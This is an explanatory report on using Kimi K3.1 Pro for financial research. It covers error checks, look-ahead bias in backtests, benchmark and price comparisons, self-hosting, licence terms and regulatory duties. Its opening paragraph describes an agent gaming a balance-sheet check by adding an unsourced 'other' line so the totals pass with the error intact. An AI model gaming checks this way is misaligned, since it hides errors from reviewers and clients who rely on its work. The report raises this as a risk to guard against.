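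An agent can also defeat a check on totals. If its instructions require the balance sheet to balance, it can add an "other" line for whatever amount closes the gap. The check then passes with the error still in place, so the reviewer should look at any large item without a source.

Catching the last two errors in the table requires judgement about what the figures mean, and a second model can help. In theagenticanalyst's audit of FrontierFinance's answer keys, the two models caught 67 of 73 errors (92%) and wrongly flagged 5 of 20 correct items (25%). This is only a rough guide to how well a checker would do here, because it would be checking single statements rather than answer keys.

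In a set of 100 statements with an error rate of 8.3%, it would flag about 8 real errors and 23 correct statements. A person would have to review all 31 flags. If that person corrected every real error among them, 0.7% of the statements would still be wrong, and the chance that a 20-statement report contained no errors would rise from 18% to about 87%.

These numbers are optimistic, though, because they are correct only if the second model's mistakes are independent of the first's. Two models that receive the same badly scanned table may both read 350 as 530. The second model should get the original filing and find the figure on its own, without seeing the first model's explanation. Using a model from a different developer may help, but both will still have been trained on much of the same text.

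Some tests now check for false statements. In a test of legal work that Artificial Analysis built with the legal AI company Harvey, a document that meets every criterion still gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination. The same rule would suit company reports.

K3.1 Pro can sometimes find faults in its own inputs. In one internal test, Moonshot AI had it build a simulator of a walking person. When changing the reward failed to improve the arm movements, the model examined the simulator itself. 字母榜 reports that this uncovered 36 errors in the calculations for the shoulder muscles. The equivalent in finance would be rechecking the filing when a forecast looks odd, instead of adjusting the forecast. But Moonshot chose this example, and 李娜 found in a hands-on test that the model still missed problems when checking its work.

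Human reviewers also miss many errors. Raymond Panko, in *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (1999), had students look for errors planted in a spreadsheet. Those working alone found about three-fifths of the errors, and groups of three found about four-fifths. Professional analysts may do better than students, but they also have less time. If 8.3% of statements were initially wrong and one reviewer removed three-fifths of the errors, a report with 20 statements would still contain at least one mistake about half the time.

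People should therefore spend their time where the mechanical checks don't work, which for the retailer means the delivery fees and the discount rate.

### Hindsight in tests on past markets

None of these checks detect **look-ahead bias**, which occurs when a forecast uses information that nobody had at the time. Suppose a fund tests whether K3.1 Pro can pick shares by giving it news from early 2024, asking which prices will rise and comparing the answers with what happened. K3's pretraining took place in 2026, so the model may remember the outcome.

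A model that remembers some past outcomes can score much higher in a test than it would in live trading. Suppose a model correctly predicts whether a share will rise or fall 52% of the time when it doesn't remember the outcome, and it remembers the outcome in 20 of 100 test cases. It gets those 20 right plus 52% of the other 80, or about 62 in total. A fund that trusted this result would expect 62% accuracy in live trading but get 52%, which might not cover its trading costs.

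Alejandro Lopez-Lira, Yuehua Tang and Mingyin Zhu tested such memory directly in *The Memorization Problem* (2025). They asked language models for economic indicators, stock market data and other facts from dates before and after each model's training data ended. The models could often recall exact values from before that point but not after it. Their recall was patchy, which makes it difficult to remove only the dates a model can recall.

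The same study found that telling the models to ignore everything after a certain date, the simplest remedy, didn't work. They still forecast past values as accurately as they recalled them. Another approach is to hide company names, but Lopez-Lira and colleagues found that models were very good at working them out from small clues, much as an analyst could identify a chip designer from a report that its data centre revenue had tripled.

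Hiding company names can still help, for a different reason. Paul Glasserman and Caden Lin, in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (2023), compared trading on original news headlines with trading on the same headlines without company names. During the period covered by the training data, the anonymous headlines did better. They had expected the opposite, because the model might remember what happened after the original headlines. Apparently, what the model had learned about a company in general interfered with how it rated the news, and this reduced returns more than hindsight raised them. The effect was strongest for large companies. Look-ahead bias therefore depends on the task, and it seems to matter more when a model predicts a number than when it judges whether a headline is good news.

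A more thorough solution is to train a separate model for each period, using only text from before it. Songrun He, Linying Lv, Asaf Manela and Jimmy Wu did this in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025). In a test of trading on financial news, their small models did about as well as a much larger Llama model from Meta, so hindsight probably hadn't helped the Llama model much. No fund is going to do this for K3.1 Pro, because it would mean pretraining a 2.8-trillion-parameter model again for every test date.

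That leaves tests on events after the model's release. A cautious tester would start on 24 October 2026 rather than the date of K3's pretraining, because the later post-training could have included newer documents. By early December, that gave only six weeks of market history. Distinguishing a 52% success rate from coin-flipping requires a standard error of about one percentage point. The standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / *n*), so this takes about 2,500 independent predictions, or ten years at one per trading day. Predicting many shares each day is faster, but shares tend to rise and fall together, so 100 predictions in one day contain much less information than 100 independent ones.

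Because Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights, a fund can keep an unchanged copy and test it on new events for as long as it likes. A company that offers a model only through an API may replace it during the test.

Even an unchanged model can get hindsight from its tools. Live web search lets it read about the outcome, as in the FrontierFinance question about the 2024 election. A database that replaces old figures with restated ones also leaks information, though less obviously, because investors at the time saw only the original figures. A fair test needs a **point-in-time** database, which stores what each company had reported by each date. The fund also has to block open web search, or restrict it to documents with reliable dates, because a web page from 2024 may have been updated since.

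## Comparison with rival models in ability and price

K3.1 Pro competes with general models that can also read filings, build spreadsheets and write reports. The most useful outside comparison comes from Artificial Analysis, which runs the models itself and records what each run costs. Several of its main tests involve the kind of office work that analysts spend much of their day on, though none is purely about finance.

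### The Intelligence Index

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of a model's test results. Version 4.3.2, which was current when Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, combined ten tests of office work, programming, science, factual recall and reading long documents. K3.1 Pro scored 55 and K3 scored 44.

In July, however, Artificial Analysis (2026) had given K3 a score of 57. K3 has not changed since then, but the index has become harder, so K3.1 Pro's lower score of 55 does not mean that the upgrade made the model worse. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) added two demanding tests of office work, gave more weight to tests with secret questions, and removed GPQA Diamond, a science test that had become too easy for the best models. Three days later, according to Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*, it replaced a banking test with one on business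 software and moved to version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, a programming test on which K3 scores only 13%.

Artificial Analysis changed its index again on 27 October, three days after the launch. On version 5, K3.1 Pro scored 46 and the leader, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The gap between the best open-weight model and the best model overall grew from 3 points to 12, although neither model had changed.

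About 8.5 points of the 12-point gap between Opus 5.5 and K3.1 Pro come from three tests that have little to do with company accounts. Opus 5.5 scored 68% on HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard expert questions, and K3.1 Pro scored 37%. The test has a weight of 10%, so this 31-point difference adds 3.1 points to the gap. Terminal-Bench-Science (59% against 34%, with a weight of 15%) adds about 3.8 points, and a test of research-level physics (61% against 45%, with a weight of 10%) adds another 1.6. Version 5 also dropped GDPval-AA, an office-work test on which K3.1 Pro had nearly matched Opus 5.5.

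An investment firm should therefore not read too much into either score. K3.1 Pro looked almost level with the best models at 55 partly because office work counted for more, and it looks far behind at 46 partly because physics counts for more.

### Office work and the Elo scale

GDPval-AA covers tasks common in finance, healthcare, law and other large fields, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. Models have to produce documents, spreadsheets and diagrams. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* explains that two models respond to the same prompt and a third, Gemini 3 Pro in the January version, compares the results.

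Artificial Analysis turns many such comparisons into **Elo** ratings, a scale that comes from chess. If model A has the rating *R*(A) and model B has *R*(B), the expected chance that A wins is:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*(B) − *R*(A)) / 400))

Franzen reports ratings of 1,534 for K3 and 1,846 for K3.1 Pro. With a 312-point lead, K3.1 Pro should win 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.78)), or about 86%, of its comparisons with K3. Opus 5.5 is rated 1,866, 20 points above K3.1 Pro, so it should win about 53% of comparisons between the two.

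Elo ratings compare models only within one version of a test. K3's rating was 1,668 on version 2 of GDPval-AA in July and 1,534 on version 2.1 in October. The ratings also don't measure how often the work is correct. If two models make the same mistake, such as using a retailer's unrestated revenue, one of them still wins the comparison, perhaps because its charts are better.

AutomationBench-AA tests whether a model can carry out tasks across several business programs, such as finding a customer's record in one and updating an order in another. A model gets no credit for a task if it breaks one of the rules, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. K3.1 Pro completed 73% of the tasks, compared with 58% for K3 and 70% for Opus 5.5. Because the test has 657 tasks, the standard error of each score is below two points, so the gain over K3 is clearly real, but the lead over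 Opus 5.5 might not be. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did better than all three, with 78%.

The GDP.pdf benchmark tests work that is closer to reading annual reports. Its 100 tasks use 4,592 pages of PDFs, or about 46 pages per task. An answer passes only if it meets every criterion for its task. K3.1 Pro passed 31% of the tasks and Opus 5.5 passed 26%.

That lead is small for this test. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reports that Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon scored 33.4% at its "high" reasoning setting but 28.0% at "xhigh", which uses more reasoning. A five-point lead is not a good reason to choose a model if a change in one setting can lower the score by more than that. All these models also fail about two-thirds or more of the tasks.

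AA-Briefcase is the test that looks most like an analyst's job. Its 91 tasks belong to four large projects with thousands of source files, and the models must produce files such as spreadsheets and presentations. The rating combines correctness, quality of analysis and presentation. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 led in late October with 1,812. K3.1 Pro had 1,678, a little ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder with 1,659 and Grok 4.7 with 1,638. Neon reached 1,700 in November.

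Sonnet 5.5 may be Moonshot's most awkward competitor. Franzen describes K3.1 Pro as "priced alongside Sonnet", so a customer who only wants good office work through an API can get the higher-rated Sonnet for about the same price per token. Opus 5.5, which Moonshot chose for its own comparison, costs twice as much.

### Better at finance or better at everything?

K3.1 Pro improved far more on some of Artificial Analysis's tests than on others.

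| Test | What it covers | K3 | K3.1 Pro | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Programming with a command line | 13% | 67% | 54 points |
| AutomationBench-AA | Tasks across business software | 58% | 73% | 15 points |
| GDPval-AA v2.1 | Professional documents and spreadsheets | 1,534 | 1,846 | 312 Elo |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Hard expert questions | 47% | 52% | 5 points |
| CritPt | Research-level physics | 23% | 25% | 2 points |
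| SciCode | Scientific programming | 59% | 61% | 2 points |

The first three tests require a model to work through a task and deliver a result. Of the last three, two mainly test knowledge and reasoning, and the other covers short pieces of scientific code. The largest gain is in programming, which suggests that K3.1 Pro became a better agent in general, and that alone would improve its financial research.

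This doesn't rule out an additional gain from the finance training. If there was one, the finance tasks in GDPval-AA should have improved more than the legal and medical ones, but the overall rating doesn't separate them. K3.1 Pro's better result on FrontierFinance fits either explanation.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a Finance & Accounting Index. It combines seven tests that were all in the general index too, including Humanity's Last Exam and the test of factual recall, so a model can rank high on it without any special skill in finance. The company's AA-AnalystAgent test is more useful to an analyst because it covers quantitative analysis of spreadsheets and documents.

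### The competing launches

The PYMNTS article that described K3.1 Pro as tuned for financial research was mostly about news from Google and OpenAI. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which PYMNTS describes as built to find and fix security flaws, had taken first place on the Intelligence Index, and OpenAI had halved the price of its mid-tier model.

Carbon took the lead on version 5 of the general index with a score of 59, 13 points above K3.1 Pro's 46. K3.1 Pro's score of 55 from a few days earlier was on a different version, so it isn't directly comparable. Carbon was somewhat worse than K3.1 Pro at the work most relevant to analysts. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports a rating of 1,609 for Carbon on AA-Briefcase, 69 below K3.1 Pro. At first, only users selected by Google could try Carbon.

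OpenAI's price cut was arguably worse news for Moonshot than Carbon was. K3.1 Pro appeals mainly because it does nearly the best work for less money, and a cheaper mid-tier model from OpenAI competes for the same customers. OpenAI already had a very cheap rival in GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored 52 on the older index in September, three points below K3.1 Pro's later score. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Argon cost $1.99 per task, 2.7 times as much as Sol, which puts Sol at about $0.74. K3.1 Pro cost $2.11 on the same series of tests. On version 5, Sol is nine points ahead.

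The top of the ranking soon changed again. Carbon was fourth by the time Google opened it to paying developers on 10 November. On 18 November, Gemini 4 Neon, Google's fourth model in seven weeks, came third with 61 points, behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, published on 4 December, gives K3.1 Pro 46 to 47 points, 11 to 12 behind the leading closed models. That gap seems to date from October, because Neon was 14 or 15 points ahead of K3.1 Pro and two models were ahead of Neon.

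K3.1 Pro looks much closer to closed models when the gap is measured in time. EconoTimes also reports that it reached the level of a closed American model within 93 days, on a separate index that Artificial Analysis designed to track progress over time. Amazon's Ergo, another open-weight model, took 177 days to reach the level of Claude Fable 5. A three-month lag can coincide with a gap of about 15 points when the leading companies release better models every few weeks. K3.1 Pro does roughly what a very good closed model did in the summer of 2026, so a firm that found such a model good enough for reviewing earnings in July could use K3.1 Pro for the same work.

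### What one report costs

Companies usually charge separately for three kinds of tokens. **New input** is text that the model processes for the first time, such as a filing. **Cached input** is text that the model processed in an earlier step and can reuse cheaply. **Output** is everything the model writes, including its reasoning.

K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million tokens of new input, $0.20 per million of cached input and $10 per million of output. For a company report with 0.5 million tokens of new input, 5 million of cached input and 60,000 of output, the bill is:

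0.5 × $2 + 5 × $0.20 + 0.06 × $10 = $1.00 + $1.00 + $0.60 = $2.60

The cached input is ten times as large as the new input because an agent sends the model everything it has collected so far at every step. Suppose each step adds 25,000 tokens. After 20 steps the agent has collected 0.5 million tokens, but it has also resent the earlier ones again and again. If *s* is the number of tokens added per step and *n* the number of steps, then:

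Cached input = *s* × *n* × (*n* − 1) / 2

For 20 steps this is 25,000 × 20 × 19 / 2, or 4.75 million tokens, close to the 5 million in the example. For 40 steps it is 19.5 million. New input and output only double, but the total bill almost triples, from about $2.55 to $7.10. A model with cheap tokens can therefore lose its price advantage if it takes more steps to do the same task.

The table applies the same example to other models. Prices are in dollars per million tokens.

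| Model | New input | Cached input | Output | Date of price (2026) | Example report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.00 | 0.20 | 10.00 | 24 October | $2.60 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro Highspeed | 4.00 | 0.20 | 20.00 | 24 October | $4.20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.00 | 0.40* | 20.00 | 24 October | $5.20 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, launch price | 2.00 | 0.10 | 10.00 | until 30 November | $2.10 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, standard price | 4.00 | 0.20 | 20.00 | from 1 December | $4.20 |
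| Gemini 4 Neon | 3.00 | 0.30* | 15.00 | 18 November | $3.90 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, off-peak | 0.66 | 0.022 | 1.98 | 11 November | $0.56 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017, off-peak | 0.15 | 0.015* | 0.60 | 24 October | $0.19 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.15 | 0.015* | 0.60 | 24 October | $0.19 |

\* Assumes that cached input costs a tenth of new input, as it does at Moonshot.

The prices for Carbon and DeepSeek V4 Pro come from *제미나이 4 카본, 딥시크 V4 프로보다 37점 높지만 작업당 비용은 4.4배 비싸다* (송, 2026). In November, Carbon would have produced the example report for 50 cents less than K3.1 Pro. On 1 December, Google doubled all three of Carbon's prices, and Carbon became $1.60 more expensive.

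DeepSeek doubles its prices at peak times, which for V4 Pro are 9 a.m. to noon and 2 to 6 p.m. Beijing time on weekdays. A bank in New York would pay the lower price throughout its office hours, while one in Shanghai would pay the higher price for most of the working day. V4 Pro accepts only text, so it can't read a scanned filing unless other software converts the filing first.

The two Flash models are K3.1 Pro's most serious rivals on price. 虎嗅网 calculates that a million tokens each of new input and output cost $12 with K3.1 Pro and $0.75 with either MiniMax or off-peak DeepSeek, a sixteenth as much. Three months after K3 came out, both Flash models had roughly caught up with it on the older index, where DeepSeek's scored about 45 and MiniMax's about 43, compared with K3's 44. Anyone who was satisfied with K3's work in September has good reason to try them before paying for K3.1 Pro.

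### When the cheaper model costs more

As 虎嗅网 also points out, retries and corrections by people can use up what a firm saves on tokens. Suppose that an attempt costs *c* in tokens, that a person's time for checking it costs *h*, and that the report is acceptable with probability *p*. If a failed attempt leads to a fresh one with the same chance of success, the average cost of an acceptable report is:

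Cost = (*c* + *h*) / *p*

In the next table, an analyst who costs $100 an hour spends 15 minutes on each attempt, so *h* is $25. The success rates are invented.

| Model | Tokens per attempt | Success rate | Token cost per acceptable report | Total cost per acceptable report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Flash model | $0.19 | 30% | $0.63 | $84 |
| K3.1 Pro | $2.60 | 60% | $4.33 | $46 |
| A model at twice K3.1 Pro's price | $5.20 | 70% | $7.43 | $43 |

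The Flash model is by far the cheapest if only token costs are counted. When the analyst's time is included, it is the most expensive, and the model with the highest price per token is the cheapest. With these numbers, that model costs less overall than K3.1 Pro, which succeeds 60% of the time, if its own success rate is above about 66%, while the Flash model would need a rate of about 55%. The difference may be even larger on hard tasks, because a model that has misread a filing once is likely to misread it again on the next attempt.

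The ranking changes back for work that needs little checking, because the token price is then most of the cost. For example, a fund that wants the next results date for 2,000 companies can check the answers automatically. It could reasonably use a Flash model for this and a stronger one for valuations.

Artificial Analysis measures token costs on real tasks, so its figures include the cost of long-winded answers and extra steps. *키미 K3.1 프로, 오푸스 5.5보다 작업당 비용 2.8배 저렴* (송, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro cost $2.11 per task on the older index, while Opus 5.5 cost $5.98 at its maximum reasoning setting. The relative difference is larger than the difference in token prices, since Opus 5.5 costs only twice as much per token. GPT-6 Astra cost $3.26 per task.

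However, K3.1 Pro is wordy by most other standards. It generated 150 million tokens during the index tests, compared with 87 million for the median model. It also produces only about 77 tokens per second, so the 60,000 output tokens in the example report would take 13 minutes, excluding searches and calculations. The Highspeed version should cut this to between four and seven minutes for an extra $1.60, which is worth paying if an analyst is waiting for the report but not if it runs overnight.

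A model that is cheaper on a general index can cost more on long office tasks. In July, K3 cost $0.94 per task on the general index, about half as much as Claude Opus 4.8. On the long tasks in AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis found that K3 cost more than Opus 4.8 and took nearly an hour per task on average, though it also did better work, with a rating of 1,543 against 1,347. A bank that used the general index to budget for long research projects would have been badly wrong, and the same could happen with K3.1 Pro.

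### Rival finance products

When a finance team chooses a model, it also chooses the product built around it. Moonshot's September package supplies Kimi's data connections and written procedures for financial work, and Moonshot's American competitors offer some of the same features.

Kimi's Chinese data sources, such as Wind and Eastmoney, are a better reason to choose it than its access to S&P Global, which Claude and ChatGPT can also connect to. This is especially true for a fund that follows companies in Shanghai or Shenzhen. For such work, the quality of a model's data connection may matter more than its score on the general index. A stronger model that has to search the web for a Chinese company's accounts could easily do worse than a weaker one with a good database.

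OpenAI makes the most direct claim about spreadsheets. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra leads its competitors on finance deliverables such as valuation workbooks, the same kind of work as Moonshot's Nvidia demonstration. Moonshot reports only a 14% gain over its own K3 on a private test, so the two claims don't show which model builds the better workbook.

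OpenAI also says GPT-6.2 Astra beats Claude Fable 5.2 on legal tasks at a sixth of the cost. According to PYMNTS, Neon scores highest on tests of legal and tax work and costs less than half as much as the leading models. Tax work uses some of the same skills as reviewing accounts, including finding the right rule and applying it to the right figure, but it doesn't require a forecast or valuation. Anthropic's best independent results are in general office work, where Sonnet 5.5 led AA-Briefcase and Opus 5.5 was slightly ahead of K3.1 Pro on GDPval-AA.

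Moonshot compared K3.1 Pro with Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on OfficeQA Pro v2. OpenAI and Anthropic had both released newer models by December, so even a clear win in October would not have settled which company was ahead. Firms can download K3.1 Pro, which is a more lasting advantage over all of these products than a benchmark lead would be.

### The allegation of paid promotion

K3.1 Pro's launch also led to an allegation of paid influencer promotion on the social network X. Franzen mentions it in the headline of an otherwise favourable article, but only as an allegation. The accusation alone doesn't show who received money or whether Moonshot paid it.

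Even if the claim were true, it would not affect the results from Artificial Analysis, which ran its own tests. It would be a reason to trust the enthusiastic posts and demonstrations around the launch less. A video of a polished valuation workbook is weak evidence anyway, because the person posting it can pick the best of many attempts, and payment would give them another reason to do so.

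## What a financial firm must settle before using it

Moonshot says dozens of financial institutions were working with Kimi by September 2026. 华尔街见闻 names four of them: the state-owned bank ICBC, the brokerage CSC Financial, the investment bank CICC and the fund company E Fund. Some institutions use Moonshot's models, its business edition or Kimi Work, while others are developing products with the company, so the list doesn't show how many analysts rely on Kimi for research.

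The best-documented case is CSC Financial's trial of an agent that drafts bond trustee reports. A bond trustee looks after the interests of bondholders and has to send them a short report when the issuer announces something important. The agent identified what the issuer had announced, picked out the affected bonds and drafted the report. Employees reviewed the drafts and made the decisions. The trial covered over 60 reports for more than 50 issuers with over 100 outstanding bonds. Staff time per report fell from about 30 minutes to 10, saving around 20 hours over 60 reports. Connecting the agent to CSC's systems took three working days instead of the planned two months.

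These results come from Moonshot's September announcement, which gives no error rate, and both parties have an interest in the trial's success. The reports are routine documents with no forecast or valuation, and the trial took place before K3.1 Pro existed. The trial is decent evidence that Kimi can speed up standard paperwork, but almost no evidence of whether K3.1 Pro can judge what a company is worth.

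Moonshot also claims savings on work closer to research. The workbook for a commercial space company took half a day to one day of staff time instead of five to seven days, and a report on quantum technology took about two days instead of 10 to 20. Each is a single case, and the size of the savings depends heavily on how Moonshot estimated the time the old method would have taken.

Samuel Fischer, who manages Deutsche Bank's Beijing branch, appeared in Moonshot's promotional video for the finance package, but his appearance doesn't prove that the bank bought it. China Money Network says it is unclear whether the bank is a customer, and Moonshot did not answer its questions about this.

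CSC itself doesn't depend on Moonshot alone. The sponsored Caixin article *从信谛听到智能体生态* (2026) describes how the brokerage put 17 finance skills and six specialised agents on WorkBuddy, Tencent's competing platform.

### Three ways to run the model

A firm can use Moonshot's service, rent the model from another cloud company, or run the weights, which Moonshot published in November, on its own computers.

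| | Moonshot's service | Another company's cloud | The firm's own computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see the firm's documents | Moonshot | The cloud company | The firm |
| Special hardware needed | None | None | At least one very large server |
| Who installs updates | Moonshot | The cloud company | The firm |

In all three cases, the agent also sends its queries to outside databases and search engines. A search for the name of an unannounced takeover target can reveal a lot, even if the model runs on the firm's own servers.

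Moonshot's terms differ greatly depending on how a firm buys the service. An analyst's personal account is the worst choice for confidential work. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Terms of Services* (2026) limits the consumer service to purposes such as personal study, research and entertainment, warns that its output can't replace professional financial advice, and requires users to mask trade secrets before uploading them. According to Moonshot AI's *Data Usage and Sharing*, the company stores users' data in mainland China and may train on their conversations after removing everything that identifies an individual. A draft takeover offer would still be confidential after those details were removed. Users can opt out of training, which takes up to 30 days.

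Paying business customers get better terms. Moonshot AI promises in *Data processing & security* not to train on anything customers send through the API. *Kimi Business* offers an isolated workspace for $599 per person per year, also without training on the data. Moonshot still processes the documents on its servers. The API also automatically screens content for prohibited material, so a legitimate report on a fraud case could conceivably trigger an error.

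It is less clear where the API processes data. *Moonshot AI*, a page by the reseller Opper, states that a Singapore company operates the API on servers around the world, with no guarantee that data stays in the European Union. The page about storage in mainland China is mainly for chatbot users. A bank in Frankfurt should therefore have its contract specify the location.

Renting K3.1 Pro from a cloud company makes most sense for a firm that already keeps its documents there, because no new company sees them. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, found seven companies offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter on the day Moonshot published the model's weights, mostly at Moonshot's own price. The cloud company may add conditions, as Databricks does by forbidding customers from using Kimi models or their output to develop competing AI systems. A bank that wanted to train its own small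 model on reports written by Kimi would need a lawyer to determine whether the ban applies.

### The hardware

K3's weights use about four bits per parameter, and K3.1 Pro has the same number of parameters. The memory needed for the weights is therefore:

2.8 trillion × 4 bits / 8 bits per byte = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

The published files for K3 are larger, at 1.56 terabytes, partly because the number format, MXFP4, adds an eight-bit scaling factor to every block of 32 parameters. This raises the average to 4.25 bits per parameter and the total to about 1.49 terabytes. The rest probably comes from parts of the model that Moonshot stores at higher precision.

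The model's weights have to fit in the AI processors' fast memory, with room left for the text the model is working on. Moonshot AI's model page on Dell's portal lists one compatible Dell server, which uses Nvidia's B300 processors. Eight B300s with up to 288 gigabytes each provide about 2.3 terabytes, which leaves roughly 740 gigabytes after loading the weights. A full million-token window takes 29 gigabytes, so the remaining memory could hold about 25 of them at once if no other software needed any. With older 80-gigabyte processors, a firm would need at least 20 just to hold the weights, which means three eight-processor servers.

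TechNode reports that Huawei has also announced support for K3.1 Pro on its Atlas A3 and Ascend 950 systems. This matters most to Chinese banks, which can't count on buying Nvidia's best processors.

Running the model in-house rarely saves money. The example report from the price comparison costs $2.60 through Moonshot's API. If a server, its electricity and the staff who maintain it cost $400,000 a year, a firm would have to produce about 154,000 such reports a year to break even, or more than 600 every working day. Most firms that run the model in-house will do so for confidentiality and control.

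The firm also takes over maintenance, which means installing security fixes for the software that runs the model and testing every new version before analysts use it. Moonshot AI's instructions for using K3 with one common software library include a setting that lets the library execute code downloaded with the model. A bank's security team should read that code and keep a fixed copy, because a later change to the online files could otherwise run inside the bank.

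### The licence

The terms below are from the Kimi K3 License, Moonshot's own licence for K3. A firm should compare them with the licence file in the K3.1 Pro download, because Moonshot has tightened its terms before. Willison notes that the K2 licence only required large companies to display the model's name.

The K3 licence lets anyone use, modify and sell the model free of charge, with two main commercial limits:

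- A company that sells other people direct access to language models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use, if it and its affiliates have combined revenue above $20 million in any 12 months.
- A commercial product that has more than 100 million monthly users or earns more than $20 million a month must prominently display the name "Kimi K3".

The first limit is aimed at cloud companies. A brokerage that includes the model in a research tool doesn't fall under it, as long as clients can use only the tool's own functions. But the $20 million threshold applies to the whole group's revenue, so a big bank with a subsidiary that sells access to AI models is far above it even if the subsidiary earns almost nothing.

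Internal use is exempt from both limits, but only if no third party receives the model's output. A fund that uses K3 to choose its own investments is clearly exempt, while a brokerage that sends K3's reports to clients is not. The brokerage may still have no obligations to Moonshot unless it sells model access or the research product earns over $20 million a month, in which case it has to display the name.

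The licence also excludes any warranty that the model works or that it doesn't infringe anyone's rights. If someone sued over the model, the firm couldn't expect Moonshot to pay.

### Moonshot's compliance measures and the audit record

CSC is the brokerage that is developing the gateway for agents with Moonshot. The gateway has five parts:

1. **Data classification.** The firm decides which kinds of data may leave its systems, and the gateway checks requests, attachments and tool results against those rules.
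2. **Personal information.** The gateway removes, masks or blocks personal details that the task doesn't require.
3. **Authorisation.** Each call to a database or tool needs permission, and the gateway blocks the rest.
4. **Review of the output.** The agent marks sources, dates and points that still need checking. An employee reviews the draft, and the firm's usual approval process still applies.
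5. **Audit trail.** The system stores the request, data sources, decisions and tool calls together, so that someone can later reconstruct the task.

These measures are sensible, and CSC tested the gateway in its trial. But a filter can only enforce the rules it has, so it may stop a file marked "confidential" and still let through an analyst's remark that the online retailer will announce a loss on Thursday.

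An audit trail has to do more than save the finished report. Suppose a client asks six months later why the retailer's growth was 14.3% in the report and 20% in the newspapers. Asking the model again is no use, because it writes a new answer each time and may invent a plausible reason. The firm needs a record from the day itself:

| What to record | Example for the retailer |
|---|---|
| Request | The analyst's name, the time and the exact instructions |
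| Versions | The model, the agent's settings and the earnings-review skill |
| Documents | The new filing, when the agent opened it, and a digital fingerprint that would reveal later changes |
| Tool calls | The request for last year's revenue and the answer, $1,050 million |
| Human changes | The analyst raised the discount rate from 8% to 9% |
| Approval | Who cleared the report, and when |

Moonshot's Hosted Agents can supply much of this. Each session uses a frozen version of the agent's settings, and Moonshot AI's *列出线程事件* describes how to retrieve the event history. The firm should copy that history into its own archive, since its duty to keep records may outlast its contract with Moonshot.

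By default, the agent's virtual computer has unrestricted internet access, according to Moonshot AI's *创建环境*. The customer can provide a list of permitted sites, but the list doesn't restrict the platform's own tools. A firm that permits only the EDGAR site could therefore wrongly assume that the agent can't reach anything else. The September documentation describes a beta version that Moonshot may still change, so a firm has reason to test these limits again after each update.

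### The rules for AI-assisted research

Regulators generally hold the same people responsible for a report whether they wrote it themselves or had a model draft it. In the United States, FINRA, which oversees brokerages, confirmed in Regulatory Notice 24-09 (2024) that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to other technology. FINRA Rule 2241 requires brokerages to have procedures that ensure the facts in their research come from reliable information and that price targets have a reasonable basis. The Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation AC also requires the analyst to certify that a report reflects their personal views. An analyst who hasn't thought about the discount rate in a K3.1 Pro valuation would have trouble certifying that honestly.

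China's securities regulator similarly holds the analysts who sign a research report responsible for its content and opinions, under its provisions on publishing such reports (发布证券研究报告暂行规定). Chinese policy otherwise encourages this use of AI. Caixin mentions guidance on "AI + finance" from the central bank and three other authorities, and local measures that support automated report writing. Users of Kimi's consumer service must leave its "AI-generated" labels in place, though they can remove the visible ones if Moonshot provides or approves a way to do so.

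The European Union's rules on investment recommendations (Delegated Regulation 2016/958) suit AI-written research surprisingly well. Authors must separate facts from opinions and estimates, identify important sources, and label forecasts along with their main assumptions. They must also be able to substantiate the recommendation if the regulator asks. The United Kingdom kept these rules in its own law when it left the EU. A report that gives a 9% discount rate without a reason could therefore be a legal problem as well as poor analysis.

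**Record-keeping** periods differ. The American rules require brokerages to keep business communications for at least three years (Rule 17a-4) and investment advisers to keep most required records for five (Rule 204-2). The Chinese provisions require at least five years for research files. These rules were not written with instructions to an AI model in mind, so a firm has to decide which instructions count as records. Storage is cheap, and keeping all of them is probably simpler than having to justify later why some were deleted.

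**Outsourcing** doesn't transfer responsibility either. FINRA states this in Regulatory Notice 21-29, the Chinese regulator in its 2018 measures on information technology at securities and fund companies, and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority in chapter SYSC 8 of its handbook. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) also requires a financial firm's contract with a technology supplier to state where the supplier processes data. For critical functions, the firm needs inspection rights and an exit plan as well. An ordinary Kimi subscription would fit these requirements poorly. A firm that runs the weights itself avoids this contract with Moonshot, but if it rents the servers, it has a contract with the server provider instead.

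The hardest problem in practice is **inside information**, which is information about a company that isn't public and would probably move its share price. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation forbids people from disclosing it except in the normal course of their work, American law requires brokerages and advisers to have procedures against its misuse, and China's Securities Law forbids insiders from leaking it. A banker might be able to justify using a service with a strict confidentiality agreement, but uploading draft merger documents to a personal Kimi account would be very hard to defend.

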